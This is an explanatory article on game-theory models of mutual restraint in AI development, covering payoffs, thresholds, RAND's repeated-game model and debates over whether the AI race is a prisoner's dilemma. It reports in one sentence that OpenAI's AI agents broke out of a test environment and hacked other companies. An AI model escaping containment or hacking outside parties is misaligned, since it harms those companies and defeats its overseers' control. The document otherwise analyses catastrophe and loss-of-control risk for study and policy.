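# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken as models of mutual restraint in AI development

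## Holding back as a game between AI developers

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken are models from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and philosophers use them to study a choice facing the companies and states that build the most capable AI systems. A developer that thinks its next models could be dangerous can slow down, but its rivals may press on, in which case it loses ground and the danger remains. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, nobody holds back without outside enforcement. In a stag hunt, a developer holds back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In chicken, each developer wants the other to be the one that gives way.

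AI developers describe their own position in similar terms. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) warns that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk of humans losing control. A month later, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a statement saying that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace by September.

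### The choice and the players

Holding back can mean pausing or delaying training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause model training after its own AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, until at least January 2027.

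Holding back can also mean pacing, which slows capability progress rather than stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with two firms that each choose a speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing). The level of capability that safety research can handle rises at a fixed speed between the two. In this model, firms that advance exactly in step with safety run no risk of disaster, but firms that get ahead of it are at risk until safety catches up, even if they pause.

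In the simple games, a developer can only hold back, by slowing or stopping capability work, or race, by continuing it at full speed. A real developer can also withhold a release. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. But a company that keeps a model from the public can still use it internally and train the next one, so it may withhold a release and race at the same time.

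These games give each player only two choices, which is a crude way to model a decision about speed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, defend this simplification for states on the ground that governments tend to make binary decisions. In their model, each of two superpowers either pauses work on superintelligence completely or races and accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximizing firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Real restraint would probably involve companies and states together. Anthropic's view, quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, is that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries.

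### Four outcomes, two comparisons

With two developers and two choices there are four possible outcomes. Each cell below gives developer A's payoff and then developer B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

By convention, R is the reward when both developers hold back, and P is the punishment when both race. T is the temptation payoff for a developer that races alone, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for one that holds back alone. A payoff includes everything the player cares about, such as profit, military advantage and the chance of a catastrophe, but it need not include harm to anyone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. The economists note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

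If A knows that B will hold back, A's temptation is T minus R, the amount it gains by racing. If A knows that B will race, A's fear is P minus S, the loss it avoids by racing too. If temptation and fear are both positive, A does better by racing whatever B does, and game theorists call racing a dominant choice. If both are negative, holding back is dominant.

When the signs differ, A's best choice depends on B's, so it is useful to look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Sitting together at either shop is an equilibrium. The concept identifies which outcomes would last once reached, but it does not predict which shop the friends will choose.

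These two comparisons largely determine which game the developers are playing, under the mild assumption that a developer is better off when its rival holds back than when its rival races, whatever it does itself. This assumption puts R above S and T above P. Leaving ties aside, four payoffs can be ranked in 24 different orders, and only six satisfy the assumption. The prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, the stag hunt and chicken each correspond to one of these orders, and harmony corresponds to two.

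| Game | Temptation (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Ranking | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | positive | positive | T > R > P > S | both race |
| Deadlock | positive | positive | T > P > R > S | both race |
| Stag hunt | negative | positive | R > T ≥ P > S | both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | positive | negative | T > R > S > P | one races and the other holds back |
| Harmony | negative | negative | R best, P worst | both hold back |

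The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock both involve temptation and fear. They differ in whether the developers would rather both hold back (R) or both race (P).

Harmony covers two payoff orders, R > T > S > P and R > S > T > P, and holding back is the dominant choice in both. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985), an essay on how states cooperate with no government above them, uses "harmony" only for the second, in which a player would rather hold back alone than race alone (S > T).

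Only the order of the payoffs matters here. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticizes the view that a country should hurry to build human-level AI, presents that view as a matrix in which racing is the dominant strategy for both sides. The paper warns that the particular numbers mean little beyond their ordering. The sizes of the payoffs begin to matter when the players meet repeatedly, or when a developer is unsure what its rival will do.

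The table also gives both developers the same ranking. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) justify this simplification as a way to study cooperation apart from differences in power or information. The simplification also cuts the number of distinct two-by-two games from 144 to 12.

Roussel and colleagues drop the symmetry but rely on the same two comparisons. For each state, they calculate how damaging a loss of control over superintelligence would have to be for the state to pause alongside a pausing rival, which is the point where temptation vanishes, and for it to pause even against a racing rival, where fear vanishes. When the damage is high enough for both states to pause regardless, the result is harmony. When each would pause only if the other did, the states face a stag hunt, which the paper labels "Trust".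 The paper uses "Preemption" for the region where racing is the only stable outcome. Roussel and colleagues point out that the prisoner's dilemma is only part of this region. Deadlock would produce the same race. Unequal states can also end up in "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

### What restraint needs in each game

**Prisoner's dilemma.** In the story behind the name, the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the silent partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. In the AI version, each developer chooses whether to race or hold back. With outcomes ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), racing gets a developer 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both therefore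 race and get 2, though both would have got 3 by holding back. Restraint needs either an enforcer whose penalties outweigh the gain from racing, or repeated dealings in which racing today forfeits cooperation later. A promise alone is not enough, because each developer would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word.

In a **stag hunt**, hunters surround a stag, which they can catch only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, a smaller but surer meal, but then the stag escapes and those who stayed go hungry. If AI development has this structure, each developer wants to hold back if the other will, but has to be confident enough that it will. Inspection can supply some of that confidence, and punishment is unnecessary because neither developer would do better by racing ahead while the other holds back.

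In **chicken**, two drivers head straight at each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Each most wants the other to swerve, but both would rather lose face than collide. A developer in this game would hold back if it were sure that its rival would race, so restraint requires settling who yields or arranging for both to yield. Otherwise, each has a reason to convince the other that it will never slow down, and both may end up racing, which is the equivalent of a collision. Repeating the game, which helps in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, can make restraint harder in chicken, as Oye explains, because a driver may refuse to swerve today to build a reputation that makes others swerve tomorrow.

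In a harmony game, each developer holds back out of its own interest, even if the other races, so restraint requires neither a treaty nor trust in the rival.

In a **deadlock**, the developers would rather both race than both hold back, so neither enforcement nor reassurance addresses the problem. Restraint would require a change in what they want or in what they believe about the risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides an example, a laboratory race game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two unsafe players do better in a single round than two safe ones. Over the whole race, however, unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can each expect 59 in total, while two who are always unsafe can each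 expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the loss. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected total once the risk passes about 13%, although the unsafe choice still looks more attractive in any given round.

Deadlock gets less attention than the other games because there is little in it to analyse, which is a reason to keep it in mind. Oye repeats a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that scholars were too quick to use the more interesting games. Someone who sees two rivals in conflict should first ask whether they had any common interest, and only then why they failed to act on it. Two developers racing at full speed could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock, or a stag hunt in which cooperation has failed.

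Verbal descriptions often don't settle which game is being played either. Axios called the AI companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", arguing that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That puts R above P and makes S very bad, which is also true of a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a developer would still be tempted to race if it knew that its rivals had stopped, and the description doesn't cover this.

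Cobben and colleagues found the same ambiguity on a larger scale. They used a language model, GPT-5.1, to identify which of six standard games could describe each of 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks. The model classified 604 entries as involving real strategic interaction between several actors and matched each of these to three games on average. The average is partly a result of the researchers' instructions, which called for inclusive matching. Still, a short description of a risk seldom contains enough information to determine the signs of both temptation and fear.

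### Rousseau's hunt and the security dilemma

The stag hunt comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. According to Oye, Rousseau used it to show that people could cooperate on a shared undertaking for as long as the need lasted. In 1959 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz used the story more pessimistically, to illustrate why states with no authority above them fail to achieve what they all want.

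Writers on AI now compare these games in a way that owes much to Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which asked why states that are content with the status quo still arm against each other. Jervis applied the stag hunt to arms policy. Every state likes mutual disarmament best, then being armed while others are not, then an arms race, and likes being disarmed among armed rivals least. They may still fail to disarm, even though they all want mutual disarmament most. One hunter may worry that another has misunderstood the situation, cannot resist a rabbit, or doubts a third. Voicing that worry makes things worse, because it gives the others a new reason to abandon the hunt. States also cannot bind their successors, so a neighbour that is peaceful today may have different leaders tomorrow.

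States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, even if it has no hostile intent. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. A state that doesn't see how its own arms threaten others may take its neighbour's alarm as proof of aggression, reasoning that only an aggressor would object to purely defensive arms, and then arm further.

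Jervis distinguished the games by the players' motives for defecting. A player in a stag hunt defects only to protect itself, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma may also defect to gain from exploiting a rival that cooperates. If conflict becomes so damaging that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, the game becomes chicken.

Jervis also found such a ranking in a real planning document. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a British army memorandum about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. Nicholson concluded that the balance favoured building.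 He did not mention the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. By Nicholson's assessment, that outcome was better for Britain than two rival railways because it saved the money. He also did not consider whether the defensive advantage of building alone was worth the cost. If it was, Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma, and if not, it was in a stag hunt.

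## How the stakes and the risk of catastrophe decide which game it is

Nicholson left one outcome out of his railway memorandum and did not assign a value to another. For AI developers, all four payoffs follow from beliefs about four quantities: how much a developer would gain by winning the race, how much it would lose if its rival won, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how likely racing is to cause one. Two people who agree that AI is dangerous can still describe different games because they disagree about one of these quantities.

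### From beliefs to payoffs

Let mutual restraint be worth 0 to each developer. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to a rival whose AI stays under control costs L. A catastrophe, such as humans losing control of the AI, costs each developer D, whoever caused it. Its probability is q1 if one developer races and q2 if both do. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs are then:

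- R = 0
- T = (1 − q1)W − q1·D
- S = −(1 − q1)L − q1·D
- P = (1 − q2)(W − L)/2 − q2·D

T is the payoff to a developer that races alone, which gains W unless there is a catastrophe. S is the payoff to its rival, which runs the same risk of catastrophe but otherwise loses L. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of gaining W or losing L, an average of (W − L)/2.

Because R is 0, temptation equals T. It disappears once q1 exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold doesn't depend on L or q2, since neither affects a developer whose rival has stopped.

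Fear, or P − S, is (1 − q2)(W − L)/2 + (1 − q1)L − (q2 − q1)D. When W equals L, this simplifies to (1 − q1)L − (q2 − q1)D. A developer that joins a race its rival has already begun escapes near-certain defeat but adds q2 − q1 to the risk of catastrophe. Fear is positive if the developer values escaping defeat more than avoiding the added risk.

Suppose W and L are both 1 and D is 9. These values and the risks in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

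| Risk if one races (q1) | Risk if both race (q2) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 20% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.8 | −1.4 | Chicken |
| 20% | 40% | 0 | −1 | −3.6 | −2.6 | Harmony |

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% whether one developer races or both do. A developer racing alone has a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 9, which averages 0.5, so it would race if its rival paused. It would also race if its rival raced, because racing would average −0.45 and pausing −1.4. If the risk is 20% instead, racing against a paused rival averages −1, so the developer would do better to pause too. Racing against a racing rival still makes sense, because the developer would face the 20% risk even if it paused.

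In the chicken case, a developer would race if its rival held back. But if it were sure its rival would race, it would hold back, because it would rather lose with a 5% risk of catastrophe than compete on even terms with a 20% risk. In the harmony case, it would hold back whatever its rival did.

A deadlock can't arise while W equals L, because a mutual race is then worth 0 on average before counting the danger, and any risk makes it worse than mutual restraint. A deadlock can arise if the winner gains more than the loser loses, perhaps because AI creates new wealth as well as shifting power. With W = 2, L = 1, D = 9 and a 1% risk whether one or both developers race, T is about 1.9, P is 0.4 and S is −1.1, so both developers prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. As the risk rises, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma at about 5.3% and a stag hunt at about 18.2%.

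### When a second racer adds no risk

If q2 equals q1, holding back against a racing rival does not make catastrophe any less likely. D therefore drops out of the formula for fear, leaving (1 − q1)(W + L)/2. This is positive unless catastrophe is certain, so the developer does better by racing too. Chicken and harmony both require fear to be negative, so neither can arise, however bad the catastrophe would be.

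Papenhausen (2026), a philosophy lecturer, works through this case in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. Only the winner's AI can then cause a catastrophe, so the risk is the same with one racer as with two. Papenhausen also sets W equal to L and gives each side an even chance of winning. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below W/(W + D) and a stag hunt when it is above.

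The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It reaches 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Papenhausen was replying to Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint cannot work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", because a country without advanced AI could not retaliate once its rival had switched on its own.

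Ash's worry about defeat concerns L, which doesn't affect the threshold. A developer cannot lose to a rival that has stopped, so a larger L never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But a larger L does increase fear, so a developer needs more confidence in its rival before holding back.

Papenhausen compares this to the worry that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Calculations before the test showed the probability was small. If it had been high enough, rival states deciding whether to build the bomb would have been in a stag hunt.

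Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and the field is split over whether the risk is above or below it. The comparison is loose, because q1 is the risk from a single developer racing while its rival holds back, not the risk from AI in general.

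Tan (2025) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect. Tan compares a developer's payoff from deploying human-level AI first with its payoff from letting a rival do so. A catastrophe is equally likely in both cases and would reduce the developer's payoff by the same amount, D, so D cancels out of the comparison.

D cancels out of fear in the same way when q1 and q2 are equal. It doesn't cancel out of temptation, because a developer that holds back alongside a paused rival avoids the catastrophe. Tan leaves out that comparison by treating the rival's acceleration as given. As Tan acknowledges, this is why the result differs from that of a RAND model set before the race begins, in which restraint can be stable if misalignment risk outweighs the first-mover advantage.

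Developers may therefore race even when they expect to be worse off for it. The University of Chicago Harris School's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which firms sometimes keep racing after the expected value of reaching human-level AI has turned negative. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they raced, so they may as well try to win. This can happen in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, since P is negative in both rows of the table.

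### When a second racer adds risk

Fear disappears only if a second racer adds a good deal of risk. With W = L = 1 and D = 9, if a rival's racing already carries a 5% risk, a developer does better to stay out when joining would raise the risk above about 15.6%. If the rival's racing carries a 20% risk, the threshold is about 28.9%.

A second racer might add risk by building a second dangerous AI. Papenhausen rules this out by assuming that only the winner's AI matters. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption about states and list it among their model's limitations, because the loser might still build its own superintelligence. In the comments under the LessWrong post, Papenhausen agrees that the assumption matters. If a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, high risk would produce harmony instead of a stag hunt.

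Suppose that each racer has the same, independent chance of causing a catastrophe. A 5% risk with one racer becomes 9.75% with two, and 20% becomes 36%. With W = L = 1 and D = 9, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma when the risk from one racer is below 10%, a stag hunt between 10% and 11.1%, and harmony above that. The stag hunt range is narrow because a risk high enough to remove temptation is nearly high enough to remove fear too.

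Chicken appears in this version only if L is below about 0.8. Even if L is 0.5, it appears only at risks between about 8.1% and 10%. The jump from 5% to 20% in the table therefore requires competition to make each developer more dangerous than it would be alone, because adding one independent danger to another is not enough.

*Against racing to AGI* assumes that racing developers give up some safety for a competitive advantage, and that rapid development leaves less room for caution and less time for society to adapt. A developer with no rival close behind has less reason to sacrifice safety for an advantage.

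Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this pressure for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, while safety knowledge accumulates with time. Three competing labs take 18 months to get through the period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while two take about 28 months, with a 53% chance. Labs that follow a common rule maximizing their joint payoff take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6%. Gan assumes that the total risk at any given common pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the gap between 53% and 75% comes entirely from three labs moving faster than two.

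The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the model's settings to reproduce it, so these numbers aren't forecasts. The step from two labs to three also differs from the step from one racer to two. But Gan's formula implies that a lab with no rivals would choose the same slow pace as labs under a common rule. If a developer would use its lead to slow down like this once its rival had stopped, q1 could be far below q2, as chicken requires. If it expected the rival to start again soon, it would have more reason to hurry, and the gap between q1 and q2 would narrow.

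A developer may also believe that joining the race would lower the risk, because its own AI is safer than its rival's. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and attributes the reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose two developers each put the risk from their own AI at 5% and the risk from their rival's at 20%, and only the winner's AI matters. Each would then estimate that entering a race its rival has begun, with an even chance of winning, reduces the risk from 20% to 12.5%.

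With the same stakes as before, T is 0.5, P is −1.05 and S is −2.6, so both developers believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each thought its own AI was as risky as its rival thinks it is, they would be in a stag hunt. Temptation depends only on how risky a developer thinks its own AI is. Fear falls as its own AI looks riskier to it and rises as its rival's does. A warning about AI in general may therefore do little to restrain a developer that thinks it applies only to other developers.

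### What restraint and winning are worth

Setting R to 0 is harmless if W, L and D are all measured relative to mutual restraint. It can mislead if they are measured relative to the present and mutual restraint would leave a developer better or worse off than it is now. In that case, temptation disappears once q1 exceeds (W − R)/(W + D), while fear stays the same.

Roussel and colleagues give mutual pausing a positive value, because in their model states that pause can still reach superintelligence safely. Two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest would each expect half the prize. If R, the value of mutual pausing, is therefore 0.5 in the example above, the threshold falls from 10% to 5%.

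Restraint may also have drawbacks, such as delaying medical treatments that AI would have helped to discover. If these drawbacks made mutual restraint worth −0.5, the threshold would rise to 15%. The case with a 5% risk either way would become a deadlock, because a mutual race, at −0.45, would be slightly better than mutual restraint.

The value of winning is even harder to estimate. Papenhausen considers it fairly conservative to assume that a catastrophe is at least 9 times as bad as winning is good, since a catastrophe would mean losing control of the future and probably human extinction. A commenter on the post replied that winning could mean using the resources of the reachable universe for one's own values, so W might be as large as D or larger. That would put the threshold at 50% or above.

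The commenter doubted that real decision-makers think in such terms, but added that for someone in power today, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen answered that most government decision-makers aren't considering life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

A company could also have a high threshold for commercial reasons. A firm that counts only its own profits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, can lose no more than it would otherwise have earned. In Gan's baseline, the prize for winning is three times the value a lab keeps if it survives without winning. If that value is 1 and two such labs hold back together, each with an even chance of the prize, each expects 2.5 (1 plus half of 3). A lab that was sure of winning would expect 4 (1 plus 3), a gain of 1.5, but in a catastrophe it would lose the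 2.5. With these stakes, the lab would be tempted to race past a paused rival until the risk of catastrophe reached 37.5%.

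## The case that it is a prisoner's dilemma

People who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma accept that racing is dangerous. They think each developer still expects to gain more from racing than it risks losing. Their argument has four premises:

- The gains from leading are large, and the leader keeps most of them.
- The harm from haste falls on everyone.
- One developer's restraint lowers the total risk only a little.
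- Developers can't check whether a rival is holding back.

If the gains from racing are large and private while the harm is widely shared, a developer would be tempted to race even if its rival had stopped. If its own restraint would barely reduce the danger, it also has reason to race when its rival hasn't stopped. And if nobody can tell who is holding back, promises and penalties will do little good.

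### An early version of the argument

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out much of this case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. A company that develops AI responsibly has to pay for testing, data curation and research into social effects. It can also lose revenue, for example by refusing to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. Responsible development also takes time, which is a serious disadvantage when being first is worth a lot.

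Suppose one company cuts its safety work to move faster. Its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, so they have reason to cut their safety work too. If they all do, each has about the same chance of winning as before, but their systems are more dangerous. Askell and colleagues take this "race to the bottom" from an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In an extreme case, the winner might think its own system is worse than no system at all, and release it only because a rival's would be even worse.

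Companies cooperate here by keeping their safety work at an acceptable level. This is a narrower form of restraint than a pause, because they can still compete in every other way.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) interprets this argument as a prisoner's dilemma, but Askell and colleagues use a looser definition. They require only that each company would do better to defect given what it expects the others to do. Two companies in a stag hunt also meet this condition if they distrust each other.

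*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) has a similar gap. It calls acceleration dominant because investing more in computing power brings a strategic advantage "as long as competitors are advancing". This gives a reason to accelerate when competitors do (fear), but not when they hold back (temptation).

### How well the premises hold up

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Its first developer might gain influence over standards, access to new markets and military advantage, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organization RAND. Some advocates of racing expect AGI to speed up economic and technological progress so much that whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else.

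Being first may be worth less than this. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite arguments that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first, and say their paper analyses pessimistic scenarios in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that domination may require a very large lead, which would be hard to keep. Rivals could steal the leading model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres.

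Advocates of racing can reply that AI capable of improving itself might quickly turn a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that progress this fast would also raise the risk that nobody, including the leader, stays in control. But a prisoner's dilemma only requires that the gain from leading, even if it falls short of domination, exceed what the developer itself expects to lose from the added risk.

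**Shared harm.** Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, or $30 trillion for a country of 300 million people. No company could pay damages on this scale, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to harms they could never pay for.

Drug companies also compete to be first, yet they generally don't keep cutting safety to win. Askell and colleagues think this is probably because regulation, liability and customers penalize safety failures. These pressures are weaker in AI, because customers and regulators struggle to judge how safe a system is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. AI could also advance faster than the law can adapt.

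It is harder to explain why developers would ignore a catastrophe that might kill them too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union both risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, leaders see falling behind as a certain, immediate loss and catastrophe as a possible, later one. Some leaders may well think this way, but a government that valued its citizens' lives as Jones does would find even a 1% risk extremely costly. The premise that developers would ignore the risk is therefore more convincing for companies than for states.

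If a rival is going to race anyway, a developer may achieve little by stopping. This helps to explain fear, the motive to race when the rival races, but not temptation, the motive to race when the rival stops. If a developer's only rival stops, the developer can remove all the danger of the race by stopping too.

A developer's restraint may also change what its rivals do. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously can lead its competitors to slow down too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its rivals that they have to race as well. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma excludes both effects because the players choose at the same time. In practice, rivals can respond to restraint only if they can see it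 and expect it to last.

Restraint is particularly hard to check when it consists of safety work, because companies may disagree about how much is enough. A pause in the largest training runs should be easier to verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that frontier AI may continue to need physically large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor. They also warn that more efficient algorithms could make clusters a less reliable sign of frontier AI development, and that inspections might reveal secrets.

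Inspection alone wouldn't solve a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but a developer can't punish cheating that it doesn't detect.

### RAND's model

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. Abraham and colleagues apply it to two countries, such as the United States and China, that choose simultaneously between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI whatever they choose, so holding back in this model means keeping to the baseline pace rather than stopping.

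The country that develops the technology first receives A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B, from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

The table shows two cases in which A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. These numbers are illustrative because RAND gives no estimates.

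| Payoff | Formula | If c = 10 | If c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (both hold back) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| T (races alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 44 |
| P (both race) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 20 |
| S (holds back alone) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | −4 |
| Game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Temptation is T minus R. Subtracting one formula from the other gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first part is the value of better odds. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and being first is worth 80 more than being second, so it gains 24. The country is tempted if this gain exceeds the cost of the added risk:

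(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Each country would race if its rival held back when c is 10, because the gain of 24 is greater than c, but not when c is 40.

Fear, P minus S, is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 24 in both cases. As in the earlier formulas, the cost of a catastrophe drops out when a second racer adds no risk, so each country wants to match an accelerating rival however large c is. R exceeds P by c, so both countries always prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

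Below the threshold, Abraham and colleagues call the result a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt. The threshold depends on both the danger and how much speed helps. If the slower country still had a 40% chance of being first, accelerating alone would gain only 8, and even a loss of 10 would make the game a stag hunt.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that c may depend on whether one country accelerates or both do. If c is 10 when one accelerates and 40 when both do, then T is 74, R is 60, S is 26 and P is 20, which makes the game chicken. With a fixed c, chicken could arise only if accelerating made the world safer, which they consider implausible. Their model also subtracts c without reducing the winner's prize. If a catastrophe could destroy the prize too, each country would have less reason to accelerate.

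Abraham and colleagues conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma if both countries believe that the advantage of being first outweighs the risk. Their conclusion is more qualified than the report's title suggests.

### What changes when the game repeats

Developers choose their pace repeatedly, so one that races now may face retaliation later. Askell and colleagues observe that the prospect of reciprocity makes mutual restraint more valuable and the threat of retaliation makes betrayal less so. A repeated prisoner's dilemma may therefore be more like a stag hunt.

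The threat of retaliation doesn't deter racing if both players know which round will be the last. Both would race in that round, so neither would lose future cooperation by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the players don't know when the game will end and care enough about the future, they can sustain restraint.

AGI poses a problem for this argument because its arrival ends RAND's game, so a country that cheats in that final round never faces retaliation. Abraham and colleagues therefore include a probability p that AGI does not arrive in a given round. When it doesn't, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Each earns C if both hold back and D if both race. If only one races, it earns F and the other earns E.

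They first consider countries that choose one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

C − F > [(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

In the prisoner's dilemma from the table, the last bracket is 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back together must earn each country about 1.6 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 14 more. A low chance of AGI reduces the gain required, but it isn't enough to sustain restraint if racing alone is at least as profitable in the meantime.

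Retaliation makes restraint easier. Suppose each country holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Restraint lasts if

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by starting a permanent race: the added risk of catastrophe, and any interim returns that mutual restraint would have earned over the expected number of rounds before AGI. The right side is what it gains from cheating: better odds if AGI arrives in that round, and one round of extra interim returns if it doesn't.

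If all the interim returns are equal, restraint holds in the example when 10 > 24(1 − p), which means the chance of AGI arriving in each round must be below about 42%. If the chance is 10%, restraint holds because the gain from cheating is only 2.4. If it is 50%, the gain is 12 and restraint fails.

Interim returns can reverse these results. Suppose the chance of AGI is 10% per round, but a lone racer earns 10 more in interim returns than it would in a mutual race. The gain from cheating rises to 11.4 and restraint fails. But if mutual restraint earns just 0.2 more per round than mutual racing, restraint holds again, because an average of nine rounds pass before AGI arrives. This is why Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is unlikely in each round, cooperation is possible if C exceeds D.

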